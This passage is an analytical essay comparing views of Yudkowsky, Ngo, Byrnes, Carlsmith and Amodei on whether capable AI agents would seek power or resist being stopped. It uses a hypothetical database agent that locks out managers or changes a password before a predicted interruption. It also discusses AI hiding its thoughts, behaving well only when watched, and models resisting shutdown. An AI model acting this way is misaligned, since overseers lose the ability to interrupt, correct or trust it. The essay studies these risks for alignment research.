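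Yudkowsky agreed that the idea makes sense and that such a planner would be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. He argued that the same planner, unchanged but given a description of the real world, would produce plans that work on real people. Soares pointed out that describing a plan is different from carrying it out. Yudkowsky replied that going from one to the other takes only one line of code, a command to execute the output.

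Yudkowsky also worried that training on hypothetical problems might not produce a system that cares only about hypothetical problems, just as selection for fitness did not produce people who care only about fitness. He worried too that a plan that would harm its users in an imagined situation might also harm them in a real one.

The thought experiment shows that an ability to plan is dangerous if anyone can use it to pursue goals in the world. It doesn't show that the planner would resist being switched off. If someone interrupts it while it is writing a plan to move the records, the document is left unfinished, and nothing in Ngo's description gives the planner a reason to prevent the interruption. The finished plan is riskier because, if the planner scores plans only by how many records end up in the new database, the highest-scoring plan may include locking the managers out so that they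 can't interrupt the move.

People can plan something without acting on it. A thriller writer may plot convincing murders for forty years and never hurt anyone. But the writer also dislikes murder, whereas Ngo's planner judges plans only by their score.

### Human oddities near the human level

Ngo, by contrast, took the human case as evidence that oddities in AI systems of about human ability are more likely than Yudkowsky expects. People plan well enough to build computers, yet their goals, moral rules, styles of reasoning and willingness to conform vary greatly between cultures. If Yudkowsky's account makes such variety surprising, it fits badly with the only planners known to have reached that level. The AI systems' oddities needn't match people's, and developers might choose some of them.

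Yudkowsky replied that humans are "broken things", and that if worse minds could have built computers, the conversation would be happening at that lower level of intelligence. This explains why people are odd, but it also helps Ngo's case, because his claim was about AI systems close to the minimum intelligence needed to build computers.

Yudkowsky also thought that the oddities begin to fade among the most capable people. His example was von Neumann, who was reflective, had opinions about politics, and knew about utility functions. One man is weak evidence, and von Neumann is a poor example because he is famous partly for his theorem about utility, and a person can know the theorem without making choices that fit it.

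He also replied that AI barely smarter than people would not be enough. He thinks someone will have to use AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous system, and that this would take abilities well above human ones. He expected less than five years to pass between roughly human-level AI and AI that could destroy the world if someone gave it more computing power. These claims are about politics and the speed of progress, so even if they are right, Ngo's conclusion could still be true, though it may matter only for a short time.

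Obedience is one oddity that developers would like AI agents to have. Ngo thought that training an AI on a lot of data that rewarded obedience might make obedience about as strong a constraint as the human survival instinct. Yudkowsky asked whether he meant as strong as the human instinct to maximise genetic fitness, which people don't have. His point was that an AI rewarded for obedience might instead come to want something that went along with it, such as high ratings.

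Ngo answered that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness to aim at. Carlsmith contrasts them with language models, which learn from human writing what "honest" and "helpful" mean before developers train them to behave that way. This difference is important, but Carlsmith grants that a system can understand honesty without caring about it.

### The genetic bottleneck

Genes carry too little information to pass on what parents have learned, so each child has to learn about the world again. Ngo called this the genetic bottleneck and argued that it made people better at unfamiliar tasks. Our ancestors also had to survive in a harsh environment, in groups that rewarded seeking power. An AI system trained to answer scientific questions would not share this history. Ngo therefore expected AI to become much better than people at research before it became much better at gaining power, and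 in the meantime it could help make later systems safe.

Yudkowsky agreed about the bottleneck, and also that, in a broad sense, AI as good at science as Einstein should be easier to build than AI equally good at taking over the world. But he thought that anyone who doesn't know what the two abilities have in common will overestimate how different they are. Someone who trains a system to drive red cars will also get one that can drive blue cars, whether they wanted that or not.

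His evidence from human history was nuclear power. Our ancestors had more children because they made good handaxes and outwitted their rivals, and the genes that helped them do so also produced people who could build reactors, even though running reactors had never helped anyone's ancestors have more children. Ngo replied that this happened only because each generation had to learn afresh, which brings back the bottleneck.

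The two disagreed less on this than they seemed to. Yudkowsky had already said that a theorem-proving system trained without a similar bottleneck would probably be slower to acquire dangerous abilities. But he also said that when a problem contains many smaller ones, training tends to find one set of overlapping methods before it finds a separate solution to each. If so, developers who train one system on thousands of tasks could produce the same effect without such a bottleneck.

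Ngo said that people want to take over the world mainly because it resembles taking over a tribe. An AI without tribal ancestors would lack that motive, but it could still want power because power helps with other goals. Ngo agreed that the ancestral motive isn't the only one. Removing it would make an AI safer than an equally clever and ambitious human, but wouldn't give the AI a reason to let a manager interrupt it.

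### Restraint by imitation

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes traces human restraint to Approval Reward. He thinks this is why corrigibility seems natural to us. If someone dislikes how we are helping them, most of us think we should try something else. Language models learn from what people write, so they pick up some of the same behaviour. An agent that learns from rewards would behave this way only if its designers built something like Approval Reward into its reward system, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to do that.

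He extended the argument in 2026 in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a dialogue with an imaginary optimist. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. If an AI system can found companies or new sciences by itself, something must explain how it finds actions that work.
2. In practice there are two possible explanations. It imitates skilled people, or it searches for actions that bring about what it wants.
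3. Imitation can't take it far beyond what people have already worked out.
4. A search for outcomes leads to ruthless behaviour unless designers prevent it, and they don't know how.
5. So AI far more capable than people will be ruthless by default.

Byrnes supports the fourth premise by pointing to the record of reward-trained systems exploiting loopholes. A designer who tries to teach such a system that lying is bad may instead teach it that getting caught is bad. If the system is rewarded for making someone happy, drugging them may earn the most reward.

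To support the third premise, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. People in a similar position invented writing, science and industry with no outside help, but he thinks today's kind of language model could not. The models would have to keep changing their weights to absorb new ideas, and they would need a way to choose which ideas to keep, or errors would build up. He argues that the only way to choose is by results. After enough centuries, almost everything in the models would come from that selection and very little from imitating people.

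One objection from readers was that people search for outcomes and aren't ruthless. Byrnes replied that evolution gave people social instincts, so there is probably a way to combine such instincts with a search for outcomes. But he warned that the combination might depend on growing up with a human body, in a human community and at human speed.

One reader argued that a good enough imitation of people would include the way they invent things, and perhaps their decency too. Byrnes answered that a language model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but not the learning in between. He doesn't think notes could replace that learning. If people who had never seen linear algebra each worked on it for an hour and left notes for the next person, he thinks they would never invent the subject, because absorbing the earlier ideas takes longer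 than an hour. His prediction is an intuition about people, and the reader's suggestion will remain open until someone builds a model that keeps learning for long periods.

Another reader questioned whether human influence would fade, since developers could keep training the model's character while it learned, and the model might interpret new experiences through its existing values, as people do. If a tenth of every update came from character training, its share would never fall below a tenth, however long the model kept learning. This is a good answer to the claim that the influence must disappear, but nobody knows whether a tenth would be enough.

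A third reader said that a person who only pretended to care about their friends would do badly, because people are good at reading one another. The reader argued that this pressure made humans less ruthless, and that AI developers could apply more of it because they can look inside a system. Byrnes replied that a clever, ruthless agent can act like a kind one while someone is watching. If developers penalised every bad thought they found, they might teach the system to hide its thoughts. The proposal would therefore work only if developers got better at inspecting AI systems as fast as the systems improved.

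### Motives that don't have to be perfect

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current methods will give AI systems a tangle of strange drives, and that a superintelligent system would reshape the world to suit those drives, leaving a world worthless to people. Carlsmith accepts that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong long-term values could end this way, but he denies that safe AI must have values that would lead to good outcomes under such optimisation.

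He argues that developers need an AI that follows instructions and refuses to go rogue in the situations it will really meet, not one they could trust to rule the universe. An AI with odd motives may be good enough for that, just as an image classifier can recognise cats reliably even though certain altered pictures would fool it and not a person. Suppose an AI cares about "schmonesty", which matched honesty throughout its training but differs from it in some unusual cases. That is a disaster only if those cases arise and the AI does something catastrophic in them.

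Carlsmith wants an AI agent to judge actions as well as outcomes. Someone with a strict rule against lying refuses to lie now, even if refusing means they will tell five lies later. An AI could follow instructions in the same way. If it only checked whether its next action followed its current instructions, it would stop when told to, whereas an AI that tried to maximise the number of instructions it followed over its lifetime would have a reason to resist, because it could follow more instructions later if it kept running.

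He admits that this could fail in at least two ways. The AI may find a route that its rules don't cover, such as handing the rest of the job to another agent before it stops. The penalty for disobeying may also be too small or too large. For the database agent, carrying on is worth 5.4 more than stopping, so a penalty of 6 would make it stop. If finishing were worth 100, carrying on would be worth 86.4 more than stopping, and the same penalty would fail. With an infinite penalty, the agent might do nothing useful, because it would avoid any action with even the slightest chance of disobeying.

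Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AI to turn down power when its drives are strange, and he says the standard of reliability has to be far higher than it is for pictures of cats. He was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, and said he spoke only for himself.

### Clean and messy goal-directedness

In a 2023 report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, Carlsmith contrasted clean and messy goal-directedness. In a clean system, such as Ngo's hypothetical planner, the goal is separate from the machinery that pursues it, so the same machinery would work equally well with a different goal. In a messy system, wants, habits and ways of reasoning are tangled together, as they are in people.

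If a future AI is clean, human inconsistency is a poor guide to how it will behave, and it will use all of its ability to pursue its goal even if that goal is mistaken. If it is messy, it may pursue one kind of goal skilfully and another clumsily, and it may show restraint in most situations but not in a few. A messy system can still be harmful, since people are messy and some have conquered countries. In his later essay, Carlsmith says that finding a tangle of heuristics inside an AI isn't enough to show that it is alien, because human behaviour comes from a tangle too. To judge that, we need to look at how the whole system behaves.

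### Whether the argument needs a single goal

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei objected that pessimists tacitly assume an AI will have "a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it in a clean, consequentialist manner. He said Anthropic's researchers had found its models to be much more psychologically complex. If the pessimists' argument depends on this assumption, and the assumption is false of the models studied so far, the argument doesn't show that AI will inevitably seek power and destroy humanity. Amodei still regarded power-seeking as a real risk.

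The essay's critic replied that the argument had never depended on what current models are like inside. Power and resources help with most difficult aims, as they do in markets, biology and computer security. In the critic's view, an AI that never sought them would be too weak to do what its developers wanted. Even if someone built a powerful AI without this tendency, someone else could more easily build a stronger one that had it.

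The reader who defended Amodei answered that having an incentive is different from acting on it. A programming agent might recognise that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing a piece of software, and still simply write the software. A person can likewise agree that an argument is sound and feel no urge to act on it.

The critic is right that instrumental convergence doesn't require a single goal. An AI with fifty goals could find money useful for all of them. But predicting whether an AI will seek power requires an assumption about how it chooses, as well as the fact that power is useful. Carlsmith makes this point about AI systems with many drives. Even if one drive favours taking over, others may outweigh it, especially if the attempt would be difficult or might fail. The critic's claim about rival developers is harder to answer, but it concerns competition between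 them and would need separate evidence. Amodei's evidence is also limited, because it comes from models much weaker than the ones the critic has in mind.

### An agent told to stop halfway

The earlier example of the database agent and the manager who tells it to stop makes the disagreement clearer. None of these writers discussed this example, so the table gives what their arguments imply.

| View | What the agent does | What would make it resist more |
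|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | A weak agent may stop, but a strong planner by default treats the manager as an obstacle | Greater ability to plan around obstacles |
| Ngo | An agent near the human level may stop, even if it overcomes other obstacles well | Training that rewarded gaining power |
| Byrnes | A language model that mostly imitates people stops, while an agent built on reinforcement learning carries on unless designers have prevented it | Getting more of its ability from rewards |
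| Carlsmith | It stops if its motive to follow instructions outweighs the unfinished job | A more valuable job, or a route its rules don't cover |
| Amodei | It depends on the character that training gave it, and may vary with the situation | A role or situation that brings out a different character |

One agent stopping when asked would settle very little, since all of these views allow for it, and one refusing would not settle much either. Carlsmith reports that current models sometimes resist being shut down, but mostly to finish the task, to be helpful or harmless, or because they have slipped into a recognisable persona. Resisting shutdown to finish a task is a small example of instrumental convergence, but the goal came from the instructions, so it is not one of the strange long-term goals that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

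A better test would compare agents that are equally good at moving records and have had the same training in obedience. Some would have learned their skill mostly by imitating people, and others mostly through rewards. Researchers would repeat the test with more capable agents of both kinds. If resistance grew with ability in both, that would support Yudkowsky. If it grew only in the agents trained by reward, that would support Byrnes. If neither kind resisted, even in situations unlike their training, Ngo and Carlsmith would have the better case.

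The researchers should also vary the value of finishing the job. An agent that weighs the manager's order against that value should resist more often when finishing is worth 100 than when it is worth 10. An agent that treats stopping as a fixed rule should stop in both cases. Amodei's description would fit best if resistance depended on the agent's role or the wording of the request, and hardly at all on the value of the job.

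The agents must also be able to predict the interruption. Yudkowsky criticized experiments in which a system learned only from situations it had been in, could not imagine new ones, and never received an update after a shutdown. Such a system cannot learn to avoid shutdown, so its obedience is not evidence of how a planner would behave. The researchers could tell the database agent in the morning that a manager will probably interrupt it at noon, then check whether it changes the manager's password at eleven.

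Byrnes said he would "definitely" feel confused if a company trained a model from random weights using only rewards and the model did not turn out ruthless. He would probably feel confused if reward training had made a model's written reasoning unrecognisable in any language and the model was still not ruthless. He added that feeling confused is weaker than changing his mind.

In any of these tests, a ruthless agent might stop only because it suspects it is being tested. To find out, researchers would have to look inside the agent, as they did with the network that plays Sokoban. If they found that it was predicting whether anyone was watching, they could alter that prediction and send the manager's message again to see whether it still stops.
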